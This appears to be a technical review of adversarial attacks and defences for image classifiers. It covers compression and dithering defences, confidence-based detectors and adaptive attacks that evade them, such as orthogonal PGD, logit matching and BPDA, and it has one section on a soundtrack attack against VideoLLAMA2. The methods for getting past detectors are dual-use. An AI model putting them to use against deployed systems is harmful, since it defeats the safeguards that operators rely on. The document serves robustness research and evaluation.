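Degrading an image after the attack instead of before it helps the defender, at least at first. When Evans and colleagues compressed CIFAR-100 images that had already been attacked, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. An attacker's change is often mostly fine detail, which JPEG discards. Some detectors use this fragility by checking whether a slight blur changes the model's prediction.

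Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors that try to tell generated images from real photographs. With budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the attacks generally pushed the detectors' AUROC to 0.5 or below. Light JPEG compression at quality 90, or a slight blur, then recovered a little of the lost performance. Heavier compression or blur did more harm than good, because it also made generated and real images harder to tell apart.

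Defenders can compress every incoming image, and early tests of this defense looked promising, but the results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the compression. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied JPEG compression to the inputs of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker ignored JPEG and 5.2% when the attacker accounted for it by approximating its gradient. With 400 attack steps instead of 10, accuracy fell to 0.3%.

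Dithering also discards detail. It limits each colour channel to a few brightness levels and rounds each pixel to the nearest one. The Floyd–Steinberg version then spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels to roughly preserve average brightness. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) dithered images before passing them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and tested classification on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Without a defence, PGD with a budget of 3/255 cut accuracy from 94.9% to zero.

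Accuracy depended heavily on the number of levels. With two, pictures lost so much information that accuracy on clean ones fell to 27.5%. With 20, the PGD attack still worked, and accuracy under it was only 7.9%. Three levels gave 91.7% on clean pictures and 87.8% under PGD.

Belousov and colleagues also used a stronger attack, SIA, which randomly resizes, rotates and otherwise alters blocks of the picture while it searches, so that its changes are more likely to survive processing. The JPEG defence kept 52.7% accuracy under PGD but only 2.8% under SIA, even though SIA was not designed specifically for JPEG. The table shows how the defences performed against attackers who ignored them and attackers who adapted to them. The two studies used different models, pictures and attacks, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

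| Defence | Study | Clean pictures | Attacker ignores defence | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Räber and colleagues | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned compression, low realism | Räber and colleagues | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| Learned compression, high realism | Räber and colleagues | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| Blur | Belousov and colleagues | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering, three levels | Belousov and colleagues | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
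| Dithering and blur | Belousov and colleagues | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

The dithering results look much better than those for compression, but the adaptive attack behind them was weak. As Belousov and colleagues describe it, the attacker reduces the number of brightness levels during the search but omits the blur that follows. Blur is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an attacker could easily add it. In five of the ten attack settings tested, the attacker also reduced the levels at every step. These settings seem to have severely weakened the attack, since in one case even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy. The 77.3% figure is therefore probably too high, and a better attack could lower it substantially.

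### Why realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

In tests by Räber and colleagues, the compressors that held up best were neural networks that had learned to rebuild realistic pictures. Compression discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, for example, so such a network generates a plausible one. One compressor in the study, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so they could vary realism within a single network.

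They give two reasons why realism helps. First, ordinary compression leaves blocky or smeared areas that are rare in the classifier's training photographs, and classifiers do badly on unfamiliar pictures. Realistic reconstructions avoid these areas. Second, the invented texture covers up the fine detail that the attacker changed, so the attacker needs a change that survives compression and still misleads the classifier once the network has redrawn the texture.

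Accuracy on clean pictures supports the first reason, since the high-realism version reached 62% and the low-realism version 46%. This gap explains only part of the difference under attack. After 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, the high-realism version still had 19.2% accuracy, or 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version had 7.7%, or 17% of its clean accuracy.

Some defences look strong only because they make gradients useless to the attacker, and they fail against more steps or a different attack. With high-realism compression as the defence, accuracy fell from 36.1% after 10 attack steps to 20.8% after 100, but only to 19.2% after 400. Longer runs of the same attack would probably achieve little more, though a different attack might. Even so, the defended classifier was wrong on about four in five attacked pictures. When Räber and colleagues added realistic compression to 11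 models that already resisted attacks, accuracy fell for all of them.

### Adversarial fog

Some attacks look like bad weather. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, added fog to aerial and satellite pictures and then adjusted it to fool land-use classifiers. They made the fog by adding up six layers, from coarse to fine, of Perlin noise, a smoothly varying random pattern often used in computer graphics for clouds and smoke. They blended it into the picture, which kept only 40% of its original brightness values. Then they adjusted the fog for 20 steps in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, smoothing it slightly after each step.

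A classifier that copes well with ordinary fog can still fail almost completely on fog adjusted to fool it. In a test of eight classifiers on two collections of pictures, most kept more than 90% of their accuracy on clean pictures when plain fog was added. Adjusted fog of the same density fooled the classifiers on 96.8% of the pictures they had previously got right in one collection and 99.96% in the other.

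Zhuang and colleagues set no explicit perturbation budget, but their settings limit the adversarial part of the change. Each of the 20 steps moves the fog pattern by at most 1/255, and blending passes 48% of that on to the picture, so the attack can move each brightness value by no more than about 10/255, close to the usual budget of 8/255. This adversarial change is small compared with the ordinary fog, and a check on image quality would probably treat the plain fog and the adjusted fog alike.

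The smooth pattern makes the attack harder to remove. After a smoothing filter, the fog still fooled one classifier, DenseNet-121, 68% of the time, compared with 24% for PGD. JPEG compression worked better than the filter and cut the fog's success against ResNet-50 to 30%, compared with 22% for PGD. The fog also carried over well to classifiers that the attacker had not used to design it. It fooled them on 84% of pictures in the larger collection, compared with 76% for the best of seven other attacks. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how plain fog did in these comparisons, so some of the advantage may come from the fog itself rather than from how the attacker shaped it. They also added all of the fog digitally, and an attacker couldn't control real fog pixel by pixel.

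### Does robustness to one kind of damage bring the other?

If mistakes under noise and nearby adversarial examples have the same cause, training against either should help with both. Ford and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where training on noisy images and adversarial training each increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest input it misclassified. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

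In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) saw a larger effect on an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between the classes. A network's ordinary mistakes lay mostly near that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest lay near the true boundary. For real photographs that boundary isn't known, so it is hard to say whether noise training helps as much.

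However, a network can become much more accurate on corrupted images without becoming harder to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared Vision Transformers with inner layers of different widths. Accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C rose from 50.2% in the narrowest to 77.2% in the widest, and accuracy on clean images also rose. Robustness to attack stayed low in all of them.

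The formula for linear classifiers suggests why. To keep the nearest mistake at least 0.5 away from the input, a classifier would need an error rate of about 3 in 10 million under noise with σ = 0.1. Cutting errors under corruption from 50% to 23% helps users a lot, but the remaining error rate is still far too high to stop an attacker.

Training on other kinds of damage may help too. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that started out blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clearer, much as a baby's sight improves. Under severe noise, blur and bad weather, these networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones. Under the strongest PGD attack in the study, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for ordinary networks. Stronger attacks usually reduce an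 ordinary network's accuracy to near zero, so this one was fairly mild, and the gain might not hold against stronger ones.

Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks did well against gradient attacks like those used to train them, but were typically less accurate than the new networks under natural damage. Under severe impulse noise, they were about half as accurate.

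## Why an attack can raise softmax confidence

Noise and blur usually lower a classifier's confidence a little, but a deliberate attack can make the classifier more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one. This happens partly because softmax discards some of the information in the logits, and partly because common attacks keep altering the input after it is already misclassified.

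### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (4, 1, 0) and (−6, −9, −10) both give a confidence of 0.94, although every logit in the second set is ten lower. Low logits for every class might indicate that the picture is unlike the training data, but softmax discards that information.

The probabilities must also add up to 1, so softmax has no output for "none of these". A classifier whose only classes are truck, airplane and frog has to divide all the probability among those three, even for a picture of a teapot. If the truck logit is 3 higher than each of the other two, the classifier classifies the teapot as a truck with a confidence of 0.91.

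Finally, softmax saturates: once the top class's logit is far enough ahead, increasing its lead hardly changes the confidence. Suppose there are ten classes and the nine below the top one tie. A lead of 5 gives a confidence of 0.943, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9996. At a lead of 20 or more, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1.

Saturation once made defensive distillation, a weak defence, look strong. This method trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, then drops the division when the network is in use. With a constant of 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a picture's logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Most of the probabilities for classes other than the predicted one then rounded to zero, as did the gradients that several older attacks relied on, so those attacks failed. Carlini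 and Wagner's own attack uses the logits directly, and it succeeded on every picture.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture the logits (4, 1, 0), and the first class is right. The attacker changes the picture in small steps that lower the first logit and raise the second:

| Stage | Logits | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (4, 1, 0) | Right | 0.94 |
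| Approaching the boundary | (3.25, 1.75, 0) | Right | 0.79 |
| On the boundary | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | Tie | 0.48 |
| Past the boundary | (1.25, 4.75, 0) | Wrong | 0.96 |
| Far past the boundary | (0, 7, 0) | Wrong | 0.998 |

Confidence is low where the attack crosses the boundary, because two classes tie there and neither can have a probability above 0.5. But the attacker submits only the final picture, so the detector never receives the intermediate ones. A detector that flags confidence below 0.85 would flag the second picture in the table, which the classifier still labels correctly, and accept the last two, which the classifier mislabels.

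Carlini and Wagner followed such a path in real networks by gradually blending each of 1,000 test pictures into its adversarial version, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose in nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Its probability therefore followed an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for much of the way and then rising steeply near the boundary. An attacker who has reached the boundary can greatly increase the model's confidence by changing the picture slightly more.

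If the logits kept changing at the same rate past the boundary, an attacker would need about twice the change that reaches the boundary to get to (1, 4, 0), where the wrong class has the confidence the right one had. When Carlini and Wagner's maximum-change attack aimed at the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the largest change it needed to make to any brightness value in an image averaged 0.0092, or about 2.3/255. Twice that is less than 5/255, well inside the usual budget of 8/255. Logits in real networks won't change at exactly a constant rate, but the usual budget seems more than large enough to produce a confident wrong answer.

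### Where each attack stops

PGD is designed to produce a high loss, so it doesn't stop at the boundary. In the example, the loss is 0.07 for the clean picture, 0.73 on the boundary and 7.00 at (0, 7, 0), so about 90% of the increase comes after the classifier's answer is already wrong.

A high loss doesn't require high confidence. If the first class is correct, the logits (0, 7, 7) give a loss of 7.69 but a confidence of only 0.50. In practice, one wrong class tends to pull ahead of the others because the loss rises with each wrong class's logit at a rate equal to that class's current probability. At logits of (1.25, 4.75, 0), these rates are 0.963 for the second class and 0.008 for the third. The leading wrong class therefore has the most influence on the next step, which usually increases its lead.

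Other attacks look for the smallest change that works. DeepFool, for example, treats the network's decision boundaries as if they were flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. It then stops, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the original one. The Carlini-Wagner attack gives a similar result when its confidence setting κ is 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, points out that another slight change to the resulting image may undo the attack.

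A larger κ makes the wrong class win by a wider margin, and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the resulting images generally lie further from the decision boundary. The table shows the confidence of a ten-class network when the wrong class leads its closest rival by exactly κ. Confidence is lowest when all nine rivals tie and highest when only one of them has appreciable probability.

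| κ | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

With κ = 3, the attack in the example could stop at (1, 4, 0). These are the clean picture's logits with the first two swapped, so the confidence, margin and entropy are unchanged. A detector that uses only these scores cannot tell the two pictures apart.

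High confidence may be harder to reach if the attacker also has to fool another check. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested a Carlini-Wagner attack against a density score, which measures how typical a picture's hidden features are. With κ = 0, the attack fooled the density score, but low confidence revealed the attack. When κ was increased to 5 to raise confidence, none of the attacked pictures fooled the density score. This was one version of one attack, so a better one might have reached high confidence and fooled the density score too.

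### High confidence far from the training data

A network can also be very confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this is almost unavoidable for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU, one of the most common building blocks of image classifiers, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

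The proof follows what happens when someone multiplies every value of an input by a growing factor α:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions.
2. As α grows, the input moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left. Since there are only finitely many, it eventually enters a region and stays there for good.
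3. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one class pulls ahead without limit and its confidence approaches 1.

If the fastest logit gains 0.5 for each unit of α and the next fastest gains 0.4, its lead grows by 10 for every 100 units. Temperature scaling divides this growth by a constant, which delays the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

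Softmax confidence also depends on how the network computes its logits. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, all their logits are close to zero, so softmax gives every class about the same probability.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because brightness values have a maximum, which limits α. Hein and colleagues tested whether scaling still raises confidence in practice. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to reach a confidence of 99.9%. After they clipped the values to the valid range, 99.9% of the pictures still had a confidence above 95%. However, clipping after a factor of 8.1 sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so most of these pictures were probably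 nearly white and much alike. They therefore provide little evidence of how the network responds to unfamiliar pictures in general.

When the smoothed noise was not scaled up in this way, the network was less confident on it than on real test pictures. Its average confidence was 0.825 on the noise and 0.949 on the pictures, and confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.827. Within the range of valid pictures, being far from the training data doesn't guarantee high confidence.

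Multiplying a noise picture of CIFAR-10 size by 8.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 227, or 130 times the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows. Over such a distance, almost any direction eventually gives one class a large lead, but an attacker with a small budget has to choose the direction carefully. In both cases, the logits grow roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and softmax turns a large lead into near certainty.

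### What the logits still show

Once the confidence reaches 1, it no longer shows how far an attack has gone, but the logits do. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) made three adversarial versions of a photograph of an arctic fox. A ResNet-50 classified the original correctly, with a confidence of 0.99 and a top logit of about 20. It classified all three adversarial versions as a radio with a confidence of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000.

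All of those logits are abnormal for a photograph. The highest top logit for any picture in ImageNet's validation set was about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23.

An attack can also have enormous logits and low confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues raised two wrong classes together, starting from a picture of an apple that the network had classified with a confidence of 0.95:

| Picture | Highest logit | Second highest | Third highest | Confidence |
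|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original apple | 19 | 16 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Attacked, version 1 | 39 | 38 | 7 | 0.75 |
| Attacked, version 2 | 190 | 189 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Attacked, version 3 | 523 | 522 | 14 | 0.57 |

The last version looks like the weakest attack if judged by confidence alone, although its two leading classes are more than 500 ahead of every other class. The confidence can't fall much below 0.5 when only two classes are nearly tied, but raising more classes together would lower it further.

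Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an attack would work on another network. Ozbulak and colleagues made 2,000 adversarial pictures using VGG-16 and tried them on ResNet-50. More of the pictures fooled ResNet-50 as the number of attack steps increased. VGG-16's confidence barely reflected this increase, because it jumped to 1 almost immediately in the single-class attack and stayed at about 0.6 in the two-class attack.

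These attacks had no perturbation budget, so they could change a picture by any amount as long as the result was still a valid picture. An attack limited to 8/255 may not reach a logit of 4,000, so the gap between attacked and genuine pictures could be much smaller.

A follow-up paper, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), turned the idea into a detector. For each class, the detector takes the top logits of correctly classified training pictures and finds the range that holds the middle half. It then flags any picture whose top logit exceeds the upper end of that range by more than k times the range's width. This requires no extra run of the network. With k = 3, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of genuine pictures in any of the five networks tested.

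A table in the paper gives the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected as 68% for CIFAR-10 and 79% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The formula behind these figures takes the highest logit that the attacks reached for each class and calculates what fraction of the range from zero to that logit lies above the threshold. The figures don't measure how often attacks are detected, because an attacker who stops early could stay below the threshold every time.

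Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get past their detector by limiting the logits, and they propose the detector only as a first check that takes little computation. The attack that ends at (1, 4, 0) would normally go undetected, because its top logit is no higher than the clean picture's.

### Fourteen networks under PGD

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh measured how well confidence separates clean pictures from attacked ones. They used 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks from five design families, including ResNet, VGG and MobileNet. They tested each network three times, with a different sample of 500 test pictures each time, for 42 runs in total. They attacked the pictures with PGD, using a random start and ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. The attacker knew nothing about the detection scores.

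They also tested the energy score, which keeps information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, signed here so that normal pictures should score high. Adding 10 to every logit adds 10 to this score but leaves softmax confidence unchanged. A third score, the Mahalanobis score, does not use the logits. It measures how far the features in the network's second-to-last layer are from those typical of each class.

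The table gives the AUROC for separating clean CIFAR-10 pictures from attacked ones. The last two rows replace the attacked pictures with ordinary pictures from two other collections, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100.

| Clean pictures compared with | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 |
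| PGD, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 |

Under PGD, the AUROC of softmax confidence was below 0.5 at every budget, which means attacked pictures tended to receive higher confidence than unattacked ones. At 8/255 the AUROC was 0.023, so the attacked picture had the higher confidence in about 98 of every 100 pairs. Confidence is therefore highly informative about this attack, but in the opposite direction from the one a low-confidence detector assumes. Flagging high confidence instead would raise the AUROC to 0.977, but only until the attacker chose a different stopping point.

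The same networks gave lower confidence to most pictures from SVHN and CIFAR-100 than to their own test pictures. Confidence can therefore help identify unfamiliar pictures, as long as nobody has optimised them against the network.

A larger budget mainly made the wrong answers more confident. In a separate test on four of the networks, PGD with 20 steps already changed the answer on 98% of pictures at 4/255 and on 100%, after rounding, at 8/255. Almost no pictures were left to flip, so the extra budget could go into raising the loss further.

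Confidence also stopped identifying the networks' mistakes. When Kalita and Singh mixed clean pictures with ones attacked at 2/255, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.920 on clean pictures alone. In the test on four networks, the AUROC was 0.10 when all the pictures were attacked at 4/255. This fits the worked example, in which the network is less confident about a picture the attack has nearly flipped than about one it has pushed well past the boundary.

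The energy score did no better because the attack raises the top logit as well as its lead over the others. With ten classes, the score is never more than 2.3 above the top logit, so the two rise and fall together. In the worked example, the score falls and rises with the confidence, from 4.07 for the clean picture to 3.23 on the boundary and then 7.00 at (0, 7, 0).

The Mahalanobis score improved as the budget grew, so the networks' hidden features still held signs of the attack that these two scores missed. Scores that measure whether an answer stays the same after small changes to the picture also did better than confidence at every budget. But PGD was not designed to evade either kind of score, so an attack that was might give different results.

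Hein and colleagues had found the same reversal years earlier. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using 80 steps of PGD and a much larger budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. Average confidence rose from 0.949 on clean pictures to 1.000 on attacked ones, and the AUROC was 0.034. The AUROC was 0.010 for CIFAR-100, 0.004 for SVHN, and 0.358 for handwritten digits, where the budget was 0.3. The reversal may have been weaker for digits because average confidence on clean ones was already 0.991, which left little room for an increase.

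### An attack through the soundtrack

Confidence doesn't always rise under attack. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. They changed only the soundtrack. They optimised a single ten-second sound on a set of training videos, then added it to every test video, repeating it where necessary.

The attacks used six objectives, first separately and then all together, including lowering the probability of the right answer, distorting the output of the part of the model that processes sound, and making the model rely more on the audio. The table shows some results on AVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions. The confidence figures cover only the questions on which the attack succeeded.

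| Objective | Right answers made wrong | Confidence, clean | Confidence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 96.0% | 0.930 | 0.850 |
| Distort the processed sound | 89.1% | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| Rely more on the audio | 56.2% | 0.935 | 0.712 |
| Rely less on the video | 18.7% | 0.935 | 0.838 |
| Lower the right answer's probability | 10.3% | 0.816 | 0.756 |

The combined attack cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, but average confidence on the flipped answers fell by only 0.08. The largest drop in confidence, 0.223, came from an attack that succeeded far less often. On AVSD, where the model describes a video in its own words, the attacks made 42% to 59% of correct descriptions wrong, while average confidence changed by at most 0.01.

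None of the six objectives directly rewards a confident wrong answer, which may be why confidence fell slightly instead of rising. The study's confidence measure, the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, may also hide some of the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives the first token of a wrong answer a probability of 0.5, and the next two, which complete the phrase, 0.99 each. The confidence is then 0.79, even though the first token, which determined the answer, had a probability of only 0.5. This effect would be stronger in long answers such as the AVSD descriptions.

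Hussain and colleagues conclude that these failures are hard to detect by monitoring the model's uncertainty. That is plausible, but they report only averages. A detector could still use an average fall of 0.08 if confidence varied little from question to question, and an AUROC would have shown whether it could.

The attack budgets were also large, ranging from 0.3 to 1.0 on a scale where 1.0 is the loudest a recording can be. In the combined attack, the part of the signal that did not match the original soundtrack had about four times as much energy as the soundtrack itself. A listener would probably notice that, even though the model's confidence barely changed.

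## How an attacker adapts to a detector

Neither PGD nor the Carlini-Wagner attack takes a detector into account, and both can leave traces a detector can look for, such as extreme confidence or a wrong class that scores barely above the next one. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search for an adversarial input and avoid those traces. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the whole defence, including the detector.

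### Three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three attackers, who differ in how much they know:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | What it shows if the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists | The detector catches attacks that make no effort to avoid it |
| Limited-knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not the trained detector or its exact training data | The detector works as long as its details stay secret |
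| Perfect-knowledge | The classifier and the detector, including all their weights | The detector works even without secrecy, provided the attack was a good one |

A detector that misses zero-knowledge attacks will also fail against better-informed attackers, and one that stops the best possible perfect-knowledge attack will also stop attackers who know less. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for a detector that passes the zero-knowledge test and fails the perfect-knowledge one.

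In Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge test, the attacker trains a copy of the defence on separate data, attacks the copy with full knowledge of it, and tries the resulting pictures on the real defence. They ran it on a classifier of handwritten digits with an extra class for attacked pictures. The pictures fooled the real defence 98% of the time, the same rate as for an undefended network, and the average change was only 4% larger. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave this defence almost no protection.

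### Two conditions at once

To beat a detector, the attacker needs a picture x′ within the perturbation budget that meets two conditions:

- The classifier gives it a wrong label, f(x′) = t, where t is the attacker's target class.
- The detector accepts it, g(x′) < 0, where g is the detector's score, shifted so that its threshold is at zero.

For a detector that flags any confidence below 0.85, for example, g is 0.85 minus the confidence.

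PGD's clipping keeps the picture within the budget but cannot enforce the detector's condition, because the set of accepted pictures usually has a complicated shape. Attackers have therefore often combined the two conditions into one number and searched for a picture that makes it small:

L(x′, t) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is a loss that is low when the classifier chooses the target class, and λ sets the weight given to the detector. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe how a poorly chosen λ causes "perturbation waste". The attack keeps optimizing for one condition, fooling the classifier or evading the detector, after the picture already meets it, and uses up the perturbation budget before the picture meets the other.

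A picture with only two brightness values is enough to show the problem. Suppose the classifier still labels the picture correctly and the detector flags it, so the attacker has to lower both the loss and the detector's score. Raising the first value by one unit lowers the loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 0.8. Raising the second value by one unit lowers the detector's score by 0.6 and doesn't affect the loss. The table shows one step of gradient descent on the weighted sum:

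| Weight λ | Change to the picture | Change in loss | Change in detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 1.2) | +0.6 | −1.2 |

If the attack gives the detector's score a weight of 0.5, it will fool the classifier but make the picture easier to detect. The detector will soon accept the picture if the weight is 2, but the classifier will label it correctly by a growing margin. The detector's score and the classifier's margin for the correct label both fall only if the weight is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the detector's score were ten times as steep, that range would be 0.08 to 0.125, and a weight of 1 would fail. In a real network, the steepness changes as the picture changes, so there may be no single weight that works for the whole search.

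Carlini and Wagner attacked some detectors without a separate weight for evading them, by treating "attacked" as one more class. They set this class's logit to the classifier's highest logit multiplied by one plus the detector's output. If the classifier's logits are (1, 4, 0) and the detector's output is 0.5, the extra logit is 6, so "attacked" wins. If the output is −0.5, the extra logit is 2 and the second class wins. Any ordinary attack that makes the second class win therefore gets past the detector. On handwritten digits this succeeded every time against one detector, while the average Euclidean change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

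The same trick worked poorly against a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the answers vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner blamed the scale of the detector's score, which came from probabilities. Probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude, while logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude. The shifting range in the two-value example causes the same problem.

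The attack on another detector had two phases. The first fooled the classifier alone. The second started from the resulting picture and added a penalty for looking unusual to the detector. The penalty fell to zero once the picture looked more typical than half of the training pictures, so the attack didn't waste budget making it look even more typical.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight altogether. In their selective attack, each step lowers only the classifier's loss if the picture doesn't yet have the target label, and only the detector's score if it does. However, a step that helps with one condition can undo progress on the other. Their orthogonal attack therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. For a step on the classifier, it replaces the gradient ∇L with

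∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

and moves in the opposite direction, since the aim is to lower the loss. What remains is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. The formula printed in the paper has the projection the wrong way round, which would leave the step pointing along ∇L, but the text beside it describes the version given here.

These are the steps for the two-value picture, each scaled to length 1:

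| Step | Change to the picture | Change in loss | Change in detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, on the classifier | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.8 |
| Selective, on the detector | (−0.8, 0.6) | +0.8 | −1 |
| Orthogonal, on the classifier | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, on the detector | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.6 |

One selective step of each kind lowers both numbers by 0.2, while one orthogonal step of each kind lowers both by 0.6. The orthogonal attack is three times as fast here, but it doesn't save any budget, because its two steps together also move the picture three times as far in the same direction. In a real network the gradients keep changing direction, so either attack may do better.

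### Success at a fixed false positive rate

An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels a picture and the detector fails to flag that same picture, so separate figures for misclassification and detection aren't enough to calculate the success rate. Suppose the classifier mislabels 90 of 100 attacked pictures and the detector flags 20. If all 20 are among the mislabelled ones, the attack succeeds on 70 pictures, but if the classifier got 10 of them right, the attack succeeds on 80.

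The result also depends on the detector's threshold. Bryniarski and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of clean pictures, then count the attacks that get the target label without being flagged. They call this measure SR@5 when the false positive rate is 5%, a common choice in earlier work, and SR@50 when it is 50%. A detector that rejects half of all clean pictures would be unusable, so SR@50 gives the detector a large and unrealistic advantage. Carlini and Wagner had recommended a stricter standard, under which defenders should at least report how many attacks they catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

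Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors whose original evaluations had reported attack success rates of 13% or less. With a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the better of their two attacks had an SR@5 of at least 83% against each detector. With a budget of about 8/255, SR@5 was 100% for all four, and SR@50 was between 62% and 98%.

Neither attack was always better. With the smaller budget, the selective attack had an SR@5 of 83% against one detector, while the orthogonal attack had only 37%. Against another detector, the orthogonal attack had an SR@50 of 93%, while the selective attack had 51%. A researcher who had tried only one of them could have greatly overestimated a detector's robustness.

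### Copying an honest picture

An attacker can also avoid working with the detector's score by imitating a picture that the detector would accept. Tramèr and colleagues choose an honest picture x* from another class and search for a change that makes the attacked picture's logits match those of x*:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

Here z gives the full list of logits. If the logits match exactly, the classifier gives both pictures the same label, and no detector that uses only the logits can tell them apart. Matching all the logits is stronger than matching only the confidence, because it also matches the energy score. If the detector uses an inner layer of the network, the attacker can match the values in that layer instead.

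Matching logits works well against detectors that rely on patterns that standard attacks produce. For example, one detector adds noise to a picture and checks how much the gaps between the classifier's logits change. PGD triggers the detector by making the gaps too large, and the Carlini-Wagner attack triggers it by stopping where a little noise changes the classifier's answer. Matching logits always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged only 17% of the pictures, compared with 71% in its original evaluation.

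The attacker doesn't need an exact match, and achieving one may take a larger change to the input than the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that matching is difficult on adversarially trained networks, and they expected the attack to work less well on those networks.

### Steps without a usable gradient

Many defences process the picture in a way that has no useful gradient. Dithering, for example, rounds brightness values. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

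The standard solution is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but uses a smooth substitute for the rounding step when computing the gradient. The simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. If rounding turns 0.47 into 0.5, the classifier receives 0.5, but the attacker computes the gradient as if a small change to 0.47 would change the classifier's input by the same amount.

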